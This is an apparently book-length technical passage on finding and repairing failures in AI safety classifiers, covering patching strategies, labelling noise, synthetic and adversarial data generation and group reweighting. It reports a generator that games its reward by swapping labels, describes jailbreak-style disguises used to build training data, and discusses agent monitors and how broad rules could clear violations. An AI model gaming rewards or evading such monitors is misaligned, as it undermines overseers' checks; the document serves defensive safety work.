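The number of rounds exaggerates the difference in work, because the team has nothing to repair when the model can already handle the situation, and most rounds near the end are like this. On average, patching takes 1/p_R, or 2, attempts per situation, which is 2,000 in all. Group repair takes 10 attempts per group, or 1,000 in all. Patching therefore needs twice as many attempts as group repair, compared with nearly three times as many rounds. If one attempt at a group repair takes more than twice as much work as one attempt at a patch, patching takes less work overall. That seems quite possible, since a group repair needs data covering the whole group.

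Real failures also vary in frequency. Suppose the 1,000 situations follow Zipf's law. The rarest comes up about once in 7,500 rounds, and the wait to patch it averages about 15,000 rounds, which is how long patching the entire set would take if all the situations were equally common. Yet patching the 100 most common situations removes 69% of the initial failures. Patching therefore works better than it would with equal frequencies if the aim is to reduce the number of failures quickly, but worse if the aim is to fix every one. Group repair is especially useful for rare situations that share a cause with common ones, because the team can fix them before they occur.

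The model also assumes that an update never breaks anything that worked before. Chang and colleagues say this assumption affects both methods equally, but they also say that frequent retraining creates more chances for something to break, which would count against patching. However, a group repair is a larger change and might break more each time. The paper doesn't test which effect is bigger or measure either chance of success in a real system.

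Grouping failures correctly is the hardest condition to meet. The model assumes that each situation belongs to exactly one group and that a repair fixes either the whole group or none of it. But a harmful request in the rare language may also use slang, and a repair may work for only half the group. An ordinary patch can also fix a few similar cases by accident. A team can check a proposed group with little work by writing 20 new inputs that fit its description and running the classifier on them. If the classifier fails on most of them, the group is probably real. If it fails on only one or two, the original error may be isolated.

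Group repair is more worthwhile against attackers, because they choose their inputs deliberately rather than at random. An attacker whose request stops working will try a close variation first, so a patch that leaves the variations open may prevent very little harm.

### The fire truck and the school bus

Chang and colleagues illustrate their argument with two crashes. In February 2023, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a fire truck at the scene of an earlier accident in Walnut Creek, California. The Tesla's driver died, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash in Walnut Creek* (2023). Chang and colleagues know of no later reports of fire-truck crashes, so they infer that Tesla probably patched that failure. They cite a 2025 crash involving a parked school bus as a sign that the patch had not generalised.

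The 2025 event was a staged test. The cited article, *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies* (Dnistran, 2025), describes eight runs organised by the Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's software. In each run, the car passed a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized dummy, although it braked. The car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a separate system from Autopilot.

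A lack of new reports is weak evidence that a failure has been fixed. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator, explains that Tesla doesn't learn of every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. The company mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device deploys, which happens in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Even with complete reporting, a type of crash that occurs once a year on average has a 14% chance of not occurring for two years. Crashes into fire trucks also predate 2023, since Fortune (2019) describes a Tesla that hit a parked one in January 2018. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023, but the five changes listed in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) concern warnings, controls and drivers' attention, and none deals with recognising fire trucks.

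A real crash would have been a better example. NHTSA describes a Tesla that hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina in March 2023, a month after the Walnut Creek crash. NHTSA puts the North Carolina crash in a broad group of frontal collisions that an attentive driver could have avoided or made less severe. Chang and colleagues would instead group the fire truck and the school bus as public-service vehicles stopped in traffic near pedestrians. Their grouping is a reason to collect more data on such scenes, while NHTSA's is a reason to monitor the driver better. Someone has to choose a grouping before doing the mathematics.

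### The case for reacting first

Chang and colleagues accept that patching is sometimes right. It takes little time or money, it fits how software teams already handle incidents, and an urgent failure may need a narrow fix immediately. They say patching may also be enough when the possible errors are few and easy to list, when they don't form meaningful groups, or when repairing a whole group is far harder than patching. They add that it may suit goals that keep changing, such as writing memes that will spread, where users' reactions may be the best guide available.

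Speed probably matters more than their model suggests, because the model counts rounds but leaves out the harm done while a repair is in progress. Suppose the stock-list trick appears on a public forum and causes five misses a day. If a repair for all disguised requests takes two months, 300 misses will get through in the meantime. At a severity of 100 each, they would do as much harm as 30,000 typical misses. A crude rule that blocks anything resembling a stock list would annoy some laboratory staff, but the team could have it running the same day and remove it once the broader repair works.

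Early failures also help to define the group. From a single error in the rare language, the team can't tell whether the language, the topic or unusual wording caused it. After five or six errors, it has a much better idea of what they have in common. Patching the urgent ones in the meantime does little harm, as long as the team keeps the original inputs and doesn't treat the patch as the final fix.

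### When to stop searching

Looking for new failures uses money that could be spent repairing known ones. The coupon-collector model doesn't help much in deciding when to stop looking, because nobody knows M, the total number of ways the classifier can fail. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require M. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

The team sorts its N confirmed failures into types and counts the types that have appeared exactly once, N₁. Then

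chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

To see why, suppose a type makes up a fraction q of all failures. The chance that it appears exactly once among N failures is N·q·(1 − q)^(N−1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by N gives

E[N₁] / N = Σ q(1 − q)^(N−1)

Each term on the right is the chance that a given type is absent from the first N − 1 failures and then appears in the N-th. The sum is therefore exactly the chance that the N-th failure is of a new type, and when N is large, the chance for the next failure is nearly the same.

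Suppose 300 confirmed misses fall into 80 types, 30 of which have appeared only once. The next miss has about a 10% chance of being a new type, so the search is still productive. If only 12 types have appeared once after 600 misses, the chance has fallen to 2%, and the team would have to confirm about 50 more misses to find one new type. If reviewers read about 100 flagged exchanges for each miss they confirm, as they did with the offline judge in the rare language, they would read about 5,000 exchanges to find that type. The team might then reasonably move some reviewers to labelling data for slices it already knows.

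The estimate covers only failures that the search could have found. If the offline judge never flags a certain kind of miss, reviewers will never see it, and N₁/N can approach zero while those misses continue. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its failures. If it splits "medication requests in Swahili" by drug, many of the new types will have a single member and the estimate will rise. The team should choose the types before it starts counting and not change them afterward.

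The estimated chance of novelty doesn't account for severity, so a low chance doesn't mean a low risk. In the running example, 2% of 7.8 daily misses is about one miss of an unknown type every six days. That may be acceptable if the unknown types resemble the known ones, but not if one of them is the stock-list trick.

The method suits red-teaming results less well than random samples of traffic. Near-copies of one attack increase N without adding new types, so the estimate comes out too low. Counting each tester's version of an attack only once helps a little. Even the corrected estimate can't account for attacks invented next year, so a low estimate is a better reason to change the testers or their instructions than to stop red-teaming. The team should start a new count after each retraining, because the updated classifier will fail on a different mix of inputs.

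## Collecting, labelling and generating new examples

A team that has chosen a slice to repair rarely has enough examples of it. In the running example, the training set contains 200 harmful exchanges in the rare language, and the team wants 600 more. It can look for them in stored and live traffic, pay people to write them, or have a model generate them. Real examples show how users phrase their requests, but there may be too few. A model can write thousands in an hour, but some will have the wrong label and others will be unlike anything a user would send.

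### Searching stored logs

The search starts with a few confirmed failures, known as seeds. A program computes an embedding for each seed and each stored input, then ranks the stored inputs by their similarity to the closest seed:

similarity(x) = max over seeds s of (zₓ · zₛ) / (‖zₓ‖ ‖zₛ‖)

Here z is an embedding, and the fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the seeds are varied, comparing each input with its closest seed is safer than comparing it with the seeds' average, because the average of a request about poisons and one about explosives may be close to neither. Reviewers read from the top of the ranking, and the failures they confirm become seeds for another round. The inputs they reject are also useful as harmless examples that look harmful.

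Suppose the company keeps 30 days of logs, which contain 3 million exchanges in the rare language, 300 of them harmful. Suppose also that the top 1% of the ranking contains 180 of those 300, and that the offline judge catches five in six harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

| Method | Exchanges people must read | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1% | 30,000 | 3 |
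| Embedding search, top 1% | 30,000 | 180 |
| Judge on all 3 million | 15,250 | 250 |
| Embedding search, then judge | 299 | 150 |

Combining the two methods misses 100 of the examples the judge alone would have found, but it cuts the reading from about eight days to part of a morning and the judge's computation by a factor of 100.

The search can only find inputs that are close to the seeds in the chosen embedding. Using the failing classifier's own embedding is risky, because it may place the seeds near harmless text, which could be why the classifier missed them. An embedding from an unrelated model is less likely to have the same problem.

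### Trigger models

Old logs contain a limited number of examples, so the team can also train a small trigger model on the inputs that reviewers confirmed and rejected. The trigger scores new inputs as they arrive and saves those above a threshold. It can be much less accurate than the safety classifier because a mistake wastes only some storage and a reviewer's time.

Triggers are especially useful in cars, which record far more than they can upload. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described such a system in 2019. He said the company's detector had treated a bicycle mounted on the back of a car as a separate object, so engineers collected similar images from the fleet, labelled them and retrained the detector. In 2021 he said Tesla had written 221 triggers, including one for mismatches between camera and radar. Tesla may work differently now.

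A trigger can't collect inputs faster than they occur. If a car meets a scene once in 100,000 miles, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week will meet it about 20 times a week. The rare language produces only ten harmful exchanges a day, so after finding 150 in the logs, the team would need another 45 days to reach 600, even if its trigger caught every one.

### Why rare inputs attract wrong labels

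A low base rate lowers the precision of human labels, just as it lowers a classifier's. Suppose reviewers are right 95% of the time. If they read the top 1% of the ranking, they would correctly mark 171 of the 180 harmful exchanges but also mark 1,491 harmless ones as harmful, so only about a tenth of their "harmful" labels would be right. If they read only the 299 exchanges the judge flagged, about 95% of those labels would be right, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. Narrowing the pool before labelling therefore improves the labels as well as saving time.

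Difficulty may make things worse. The most informative examples for training tend to be those near the classifier's boundary, and people may find the same examples hard to judge. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated that situation with a simple classifier and three public tables of data, on breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. The classifier started with 20 correct labels and acquired 100 more, either at random or by choosing the examples it was least certain about. A separate model supplied a probability pᵢ for each example, from which Uy calculated a difficulty dᵢ and a chance qᵢ of a wrong label:

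dᵢ = 1 − |2pᵢ − 1|

qᵢ = ρ + γ(dᵢ − d̄)

Here ρ is the average error rate, d̄ is the average difficulty, and γ controls how strongly errors concentrate on the hard examples. For comparison, Uy also spread errors evenly across examples at the same average rate.

With correct labels, choosing uncertain examples beat random choice on all three tables, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) over the whole run. The tumour table was the only one where labelling errors that fell mostly on hard examples reduced this advantage more than evenly spread errors did. The extra reduction was 0.8 to 1.3 points at six of the eight error rates. On average, choosing uncertain examples still beat random choice on every table, even with 30% of labels wrong.

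Uy then tested whether a wrong label does more damage on a hard example than elsewhere. When the classifier ended up with the same share of wrong labels in each case, he found no reliable sign of extra damage, and in two of the comparisons on the telescope data, wrong labels on hard examples seemed to do less. So the number of wrong labels a team acquires probably matters more than which examples they fall on. The experiment assumed, without measuring, that people make more mistakes on hard cases, and a small table of numbers is very different from chatbot traffic.

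In one of Uy's side results, on the telescope data with correct labels, choosing uncertain examples raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But it lowered recall by 3.2 points when the classifier could flag only 1% of negative examples, and by 9.2 points when the limit was 10%. Safety filters run at low false-alarm rates, so a team that checked only balanced accuracy could collect labels that make its filter worse.

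### Repeat labels and gaps in the policy

Uy recommends repeated labelling or passing uncertain cases to an expert. Repeated labelling works well against slips: if three reviewers each independently err 10% of the time, the majority errs only 2.8% of the time. If each errs 40% of the time on a harder case, the majority still errs 35% of the time, so asking an expert is more worthwhile than adding a third vote. Extra votes don't correct the label if everyone misreads the policy in the same way.

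Ordinary agreement rates hide disputes about rare classes. Two reviewers who each flag 1% of exchanges can agree on 99% of them while sharing only half their flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, chance agreement is 98.02% and κ is 0.49, which most people would consider mediocre.

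Some disagreements come from the policy itself. For example, reviewers may split on a request for the fatal dose of a common painkiller, which could come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone planning suicide. To find out why, the team can give them the same exchange again a week later. A reviewer who changes the answer was probably careless or undecided. If all of them repeat their answers and give reasons, they are applying different rules, and whoever owns the policy has to choose one. Until then, extra examples would train the classifier on the majority's guess.

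Many teams now use models as reviewers. In *CHILLGuard*, a paper on a guard model for Chinese, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four language models vote on whether each training prompt was safe and sent ties to a larger fifth model. This is fast, but a two-two tie might reveal a gap in the policy, and the fifth model settles it without anyone noticing, so people should review a sample of the ties.

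Another way to look for wrong labels is to track each example's loss during training. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) removed examples whose loss stayed unusually high after repeated training. F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, rose from 0.49 to 0.59. For the reason Feldman gives, this filter may also remove correctly labelled examples from the slice the team is trying to fix, so a reviewer should check the high-loss examples before any are deleted.

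### Generating examples from written rules

The 2025 *Constitutional Classifiers* paper shows how a team can start with almost no examples. Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifier should block or allow. It would allow a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas. The researchers used a language model to generate both blocked and allowed prompts and answers from these rules. They then had a model translate these into other languages and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless queries from contractors to reduce false alarms.

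In an automated test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded chatbot and 4.4% against the guarded one. The guarded chatbot refused 0.38 percentage points more of a sample of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. These comparisons don't isolate the contribution of any step in the pipeline. The design lets the team respond to a new threat by adding a rule and generating the data again.

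A pipeline like this also needs filters, because models repeat themselves, stray from the rule or refuse to write harmful text. To avoid refusals, Ilin et al. and Yu et al. both used versions of Dolphin, a family of openly available models without the usual restrictions.

Yu and colleagues started from real text, not just rules. They expanded a list of keywords to 2,480, collected about 480,000 matching posts from Quora, X and Weibo, and had a model turn a selection into 59,520 user prompts with as few changes as possible. They also obtained 46,742 real prompts from commercial services and had a model disguise them, which produced another 109,312 prompts. The model used disguises common in Chinese, such as replacing a word with one that sounds the same, alluding to a story or hiding the request in irony. Training without these disguised prompts lowered the largest model's F1 score from 89.8%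 to 85.3%.

The finished training set has 405,007 prompts. By the paper's counts, about 70% of them must come from other projects' multilingual collections, which the team translated and relabelled. A large data set can therefore contain fewer new examples of the target problem than its size suggests.

### Training a generator against the classifier

Rules and rewrites produce many examples that the classifier already handles. A generator loop tries to avoid this by rewarding the generator for examples that the classifier gets wrong. GPT-Red uses the same principle to attack a chatbot, while in these loops the aim is to produce training data for a filter. CHILLGuard's loop works like this:

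1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Have a generator rewrite every prompt four times, and train a new classifier on the originals and the rewrites together.
3. Run the new classifier on the rewrites. Pair a rewrite that it got wrong with one that it got right, and train the generator to prefer the first kind.
4. Produce new rewrites with the improved generator, and train the final classifier from scratch on those and the originals.

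The training in step 3 is a form of direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where r is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained generator is than the original one to write a given text, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the generator can move from its starting point. Yu and colleagues adjust β for each batch of pairs, so that the generator learns more from pairs it can't yet tell apart.

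| Size of CHILLGuard model (parameters) | F1, original data | F1, with rewrites | F1, with improved generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| 4 billion | 79.9% | 85.5% | 89.4% |
| 8 billion | 78.9% | 84.4% | 89.8% |

Part of the gain from the first rewrites may just come from having more training data, since adding four rewrites of every prompt would make the training set five times as big. The last column is better evidence that aiming at the classifier's errors helps, because it replaces one batch of rewrites with another. Adjusting β matters less than the paper implies. With a fixed β, the largest model still reached 88.9%, although the smallest fell to 72.6%, below its score with ordinary rewrites.

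The paper's headline result is a 15.9% relative improvement over Qwen3Guard, or 12.3 percentage points, on a test set that the same pipeline produced. CHILLGuard's largest model also outscored Qwen3Guard on outside sets of Chinese prompts, so the improvement doesn't come only from matching its own test set. It did less well than the older LlamaGuard 3 on chatbots' responses, which differ more from its training prompts (79.2% against 83.3% on average).

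Ilin and colleagues at Apple had much less success using a similar loop with a small classifier of 300 million parameters. They picked out training examples that were harder than average, dropped the hardest 20% as probable errors, and fine-tuned a generator on the rest. The generator then wrote 10,000 new examples for the classifier. In a further step, they trained the generator with reinforcement learning, using the classifier's loss as the reward.

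| Training data for the classifier | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After a second round of reinforcement learning | 0.470 | 0.694 |

AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises performance across all thresholds, while F1 measures it at a single threshold. Fine-tuning the generator seems to have improved the ranking of inputs but shifted their scores, making the old threshold unsuitable. Choosing a new threshold might have recovered the lost F1, but the paper doesn't report a test of this.

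Reinforcement learning failed for a simpler reason. Ilin and colleagues read the output and found that the generator had learnt to write safe prompts when asked for unsafe ones, and the reverse. The reward is −log P(y), where P(y) is the probability the classifier gives to the requested label y. If the classifier gives a harmless cake recipe a 1% chance of being harmful, the generator gets a reward of 4.6 for presenting it as a harmful example. It gets only 0.9 for a real harmful request that the classifier scores at 40%. The generator therefore gets more reward for a wrong label than for a difficult example, and each mislabelled example adds a false label to the training set. A loop of this kind needs an independent check of the label before it gives any reward.

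### Steering an image generator by the classifier's uncertainty

Image generators allow a more direct method. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step. Hayden, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion*, most of them then at the driverless-car company Cruise, use the classifier to steer that process. At each step, their program estimates what the finished picture will look like, shows it to the classifier, and measures how uncertain the classifier is. It then adjusts the model's estimate of the noise, ε, to push the picture towards greater uncertainty:

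adjusted ε = ε − w · sₜ · ∇f

Here f is the uncertainty, ∇f is the direction in which it rises fastest, sₜ is a scale that changes with each step, and w sets the strength of the push. To measure uncertainty, Hayden and colleagues give the classifier several copies of its last layer and calculate how much they disagree, using the same formula that a team might use for an ensemble. Neither the classifier nor the image generator needs retraining. The resulting pictures tend to show objects from odd angles, partly hidden or cut off by the frame.

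Researchers tested the Longtail Guidance method on ImageNet-LT, a collection of photographs with a few common classes and many rare ones. They generated 24 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes and used them to train an existing classifier further.

| Training images in the class | Original classifier | Plus ordinary generated pictures | Plus guided pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 19 | 40.4% | 44.3% | 50.0% |
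| 20 to 99 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| 100 or more | 72.7% | 71.8% | 71.4% |
| All classes | 60.6% | 61.5% | 61.9% |

Guidance more than doubled the gain from generated pictures on the rare classes but slightly reduced performance on the common ones. The disagreement measure contributed little, since guidance by plain entropy gave 49.8% on the rare classes.

Pushing the generator too hard to confuse the classifier creates the same problem as Ilin and colleagues' reward, because the easiest way to confuse a classifier about a bus is to draw something that isn't a bus. Hayden and colleagues limit the push so that the classifier still gives the intended class a probability well above zero. This is sensible, but it relies on the classifier being repaired, which may be confidently wrong about real members of the class.

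The researchers had one model caption the guided pictures and another summarise what was unusual about them, then used the summaries as prompts for an ordinary image generator. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy reached 84.3% with these prompts, compared with 78.8% for hand-written prompts and 74.1% without generated data. A team could also use the summaries to collect real data, by giving them to a photographer or using them to search its logs.

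### Simulating rare driving events

For a driverless car, a picture is often not enough, because the difficulty lies in how a situation develops. Waymo distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop simulation. An open-loop simulation replays a recording, so the other cars follow their original paths whatever the driverless car does. If it brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the lorry behind may drive straight through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the surrounding traffic reacts to the driverless car. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a motorway, which engineers can hardly arrange on a real road. Waymo presented its simulator for this work, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026.

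Closed-loop simulation also makes reinforcement learning possible, since the driving system can try different responses and see the consequences. But Waymo's August post gives no measured gain from simulated events, and an outsider can't tell how much of the company's safety record depends on them. The realism of the other drivers is a particular weak point, because if simulated drivers always brake for a car that merges badly, the system may learn that it can merge badly. Simulated perception data must also be consistent across the cameras, lidar and radar that Waymo's cars combine. A simulated horse must produce realistic readings in all three, or the system may learn to recognise simulated horses by the mismatch.

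### Benign twins

Benign twins keep the classifier from learning to flag everything in the rare language, because each twin matches a harmful exchange in everything except what makes it harmful. For a classifier that scores an embedding z with weights w,

score(harmful) − score(twin) = w · (z_harmful − z_twin)

The two examples in a pair have the same language, topic and style, so these features do little to distinguish them. The classifier can separate the two only by putting weight on the part that differs.

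In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) generated 512 trajectories (records of an AI agent's steps) that end in a violation, each with a harmless twin. The pairs are for a monitor that, before each action, tells the agent to continue, asks a question or stops it. The two trajectories are identical until the step where the violation occurs, which differs in a single element, such as a permission or the recipient of a message. For example, the agent might send a payroll file to an outside address in one and to the finance department in the other. A monitor that raises the alarm when the payroll file first appears will wrongly flag the harmless twin.

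Of the 512 pairs of harmful and safe trajectories, 328 addressed violations the monitor had missed or safe steps it had flagged. The other 184 filled gaps in the training data, such as pressure from another agent or from stored memory. GPT-5.6 wrote the specifications, turned them into trajectories and reviewed the results. It accepted a pair only if the harmful version broke the stated policy at the marked step and the safe version did not.

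The twins are also used to test rules during training. The monitor reviews its repeated false alarms and writes a rule that explains when that kind of step is harmless. The training program keeps the rule only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of a set of known violations, which includes the harmful halves of the twins. Without this test, the monitor could write a rule so broad that it also cleared real violations.

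Gu and colleagues tested whether the monitor could tell similar cases apart by pairing 327 harmful trajectories from existing benchmarks with harmless ones on the same tasks. The untrained model judged both trajectories correctly in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both in 55.0%. After ordinary training on labelled examples, it judged 70.9% of pairs correctly. Reinforcement learning on the timing of its decisions made it catch more violations but also flag more harmless counterparts, and the share of pairs judged correctly fell to 68.2%. Adding the rules about false alarms and explanations of the violations raised that share to 75.5%.

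Gu and colleagues also report that removing all the generated pairs from training led to more missed violations and more false alarms. They didn't train a version that kept the 512 harmful trajectories but left out the twins, so how much the twins contribute is unknown. Since one model played every role, it could also have misinterpreted the policy when writing the examples and missed the same mistakes when reviewing them.

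If each of the 600 harmful exchanges in the rare language needs a twin at the same $40, the repair costs $48,000 instead of $24,000, and its priority score halves. In practice, a twin should cost less because the writer only edits an existing exchange. But the edit has to make the request harmless, and replacing a poison with a cleaning product may leave it just as dangerous.

### Rare slices that aren't weak

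*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates new images only for attributes that are rare and that the classifier handles poorly. In a test on a model that decides whether people in celebrity photographs are wearing lipstick, this meant attributes that appeared in less than 5% of the images and on which accuracy was at least one percentage point below average. The method edits existing training photographs to add the attribute, for example by changing the hair colour, and uses an outline of the original to keep the face and pose in place. A vision-language model then checks that the edit worked and that the lipstick label is still correct. Between 70% and 80% of the pictures pass.

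A classifier based on CLIP performed poorly on people with yellow hair but not on people with red hair, though both groups were rare. Adding pictures of people with yellow hair raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding pictures of people with red hair lowered accuracy on that group by 0.81 points. A different classifier, ResNet-18, did perform poorly on people with red hair, and adding pictures of them helped. A data set made to repair one model may therefore be useless for another.

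The loss of 0.81 points could easily be chance. A slice that rare must contain fewer than 1,000 of the 20,000 test photographs, so the loss is at most eight photographs in a single comparison. The gain of 5.14 points could be around 50. There is good evidence that pictures for the weak slice helped, but only weak evidence that pictures for the other slice did any harm. Even if those pictures had no effect, that would be a reason not to spend money on them.

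Once the team had chosen the slice, adding more than 1,000 pictures barely improved accuracy. With ResNet-18, overall accuracy rose from 90.68% to 91.69% with 1,000 new pictures and to 91.71% with 10,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that adding many similar pictures brings diminishing returns. Controlled editing and filtering each improved accuracy. With 1,000 unfiltered pictures from plain text prompts, accuracy was 90.93%. Editing alone raised it to 91.35% and filtering alone to 91.15%.

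### When generated data doesn't match real inputs

Generated examples can have correct labels and still differ from what users send. A model that translates English requests into a rare language will probably produce tidy, formal sentences, while real users misspell words, switch languages halfway through or write in Latin letters. A classifier trained on the translations may learn to catch only requests written in tidy, formal sentences.

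If performance falls as the team adds more generated data, that is a warning sign that the new examples don't resemble real ones, since adding realistic examples should do no harm. Ilin and colleagues trained their classifier with up to a million generated or paraphrased prompts. On ToxicChat, F1 was 0.49 without them, 0.59 with 100,000 and 0.55 with a million. AUPR rose from 0.44 to 0.67, then fell to 0.56.

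They then kept only the generated prompts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with those of real ToxicChat prompts. Training on this smaller set gave an F1 of 0.77 and an AUPR of 0.79, which matched or beat every result from their adversarial loop on that test. Some of the gain may come from tailoring the data to one benchmark, since the real prompts used for filtering came from ToxicChat itself.

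For a rare slice, a filter like this should use real examples from that slice, such as the 150 harmful exchanges from the logs, even though they are few. If most of its real examples are ordinary English prompts, it will throw out the unusual inputs that the team generated on purpose.

A more general test is to train a small classifier to tell real examples from generated ones. With 100 held-out examples of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and chance will seldom take it above 57%. A score of 90% means that the two sets differ in some obvious way, and the next step is to find which features distinguish them. A difference in punctuation is easy to fix and may not matter, but if every generated request states its harmful purpose openly and real ones don't, the generated data lacks the main thing that makes real requests hard to classify. A score near 50% is only weak evidence that the sets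 are alike, since a small classifier can overlook subtle differences.

The best check uses real examples that played no part in generating or filtering the data. If recall rises from 40% to 90% on generated requests but only to 45% on real ones, the classifier has mostly learnt the generator's style. The team must set these real examples aside before it begins. That is a hard decision when it has only 150, because it can't use the ones it keeps for testing as training data or seeds.

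## Training on the new examples

The team then has to decide how to mix the new examples with its existing data. Suppose the training set in the running example now contains 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless exchanges, and 800 of each are in the rare language. In real traffic, only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, so a classifier trained on this mixture will give scores that are far too high. The rare language also supplies only 1.6% of the harmful training examples, compared with 10% of the harmful traffic, so errors in that language count for too little during training. The team can correct the scores after training, but it has to deal with the balance between languages during training.

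### Oversampling, weighting and worst-group training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over n examples:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

Loss weighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight wᵢ:

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ

Oversampling repeats an example k times, which on average has the same effect as giving it a weight of k. Worst-group training minimises the average loss of whichever group g is doing worst:

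max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ, summed over the examples i in group g

The choice of objective can change which classifier looks best. The table compares three hypothetical classifiers on harmful exchanges, using the miss rate as the loss. Weighting each rare-language example by 6.8 restores that language's 10% share.

| Candidate | Miss rate, common languages | Miss rate, rare language | Average loss | Weighted loss | Worst-group loss |
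|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | **2.6%** | 5.8% | 40% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 4.3% | **5.6%** | 20% |
| C | 10% | 15% | 10.1% | 10.5% | **15%** |

With 100 harmful exchanges a day, the weighted loss is also the number of daily misses. Worst-group training would pick candidate C, which does slightly better than B in the rare language but misses nearly twice as many exchanges overall. That choice makes sense only if a miss in the rare language does much more harm than a miss elsewhere.

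Weighting can also lose its effect. A large neural network can fit every training example, and once the losses are close to zero, multiplying them by a weight changes little. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256:1 in favour of either animal. After enough training, the share of pictures a network labelled as dogs no longer depended on the weights. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern in a small replication.

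This may matter less for text filters. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples from one class changed the predictions, even after long training. Repeating an old example gives a network nothing new to fit, so 600 new exchanges should help more than four copies of the original 200.

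Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the standard form of worst-group training for neural networks, known as group DRO. The program keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates it during training:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss on group g)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and updates the model in proportion to them. The constant η sets how fast the weights shift towards the groups with the highest loss.

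Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on classifying birds in photographs with misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds), identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), and judging whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI). The weighted version sampled every group equally often.

| Accuracy on the worst group (average accuracy in brackets) | Ordinary | Weighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
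| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

These gains depended on stopping training early or using a much stronger L2 penalty than usual. When Sagawa and colleagues let the CelebA models fit the training data completely, group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example, and it will concentrate on a group whose loss is high only because its labels are wrong.

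Simpler methods may be enough. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing classes and groups by subsampling or reweighting matched the best methods of the time. Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models, so a team with few labelled rare-language examples should set some aside to make that choice.

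### When most failures are of the same kind

Oversampling can do damage if a team treats all failures alike. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) fine-tuned an open model to grade chatbots' replies to users seeking emotional support or coaching. The model gives six scores from 0 to 5, including scores for safe advice and boundaries (whether the chatbot avoids encouraging dependence), and flags possible crises. Its training targets blended three commercial models' scores, weighted according to one psychologist's ratings.

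Failing replies were a minority, so Keeman and Keeman included each one three times in the training data. But 92% of the failing replies involved advice or boundaries, and 69% involved nothing else. Tripling them raised the share of training examples with a boundary failure from 17% to 36%, and the share with an advice failure from 6% to 13%. The judge learnt to mark replies down indiscriminately on both scores. In the next version, Keeman and Keeman oversampled only the rarer kinds of failure.

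| | Original model | All failures tripled | Only rarer failures oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Agreement on the overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Share of failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

Agreement is measured by the intraclass correlation with the target scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Adjusting the damaged version's scores after training closed only about 16% of the gap in overall agreement and caught no more failures, because the judge had ranked the replies in the wrong order.

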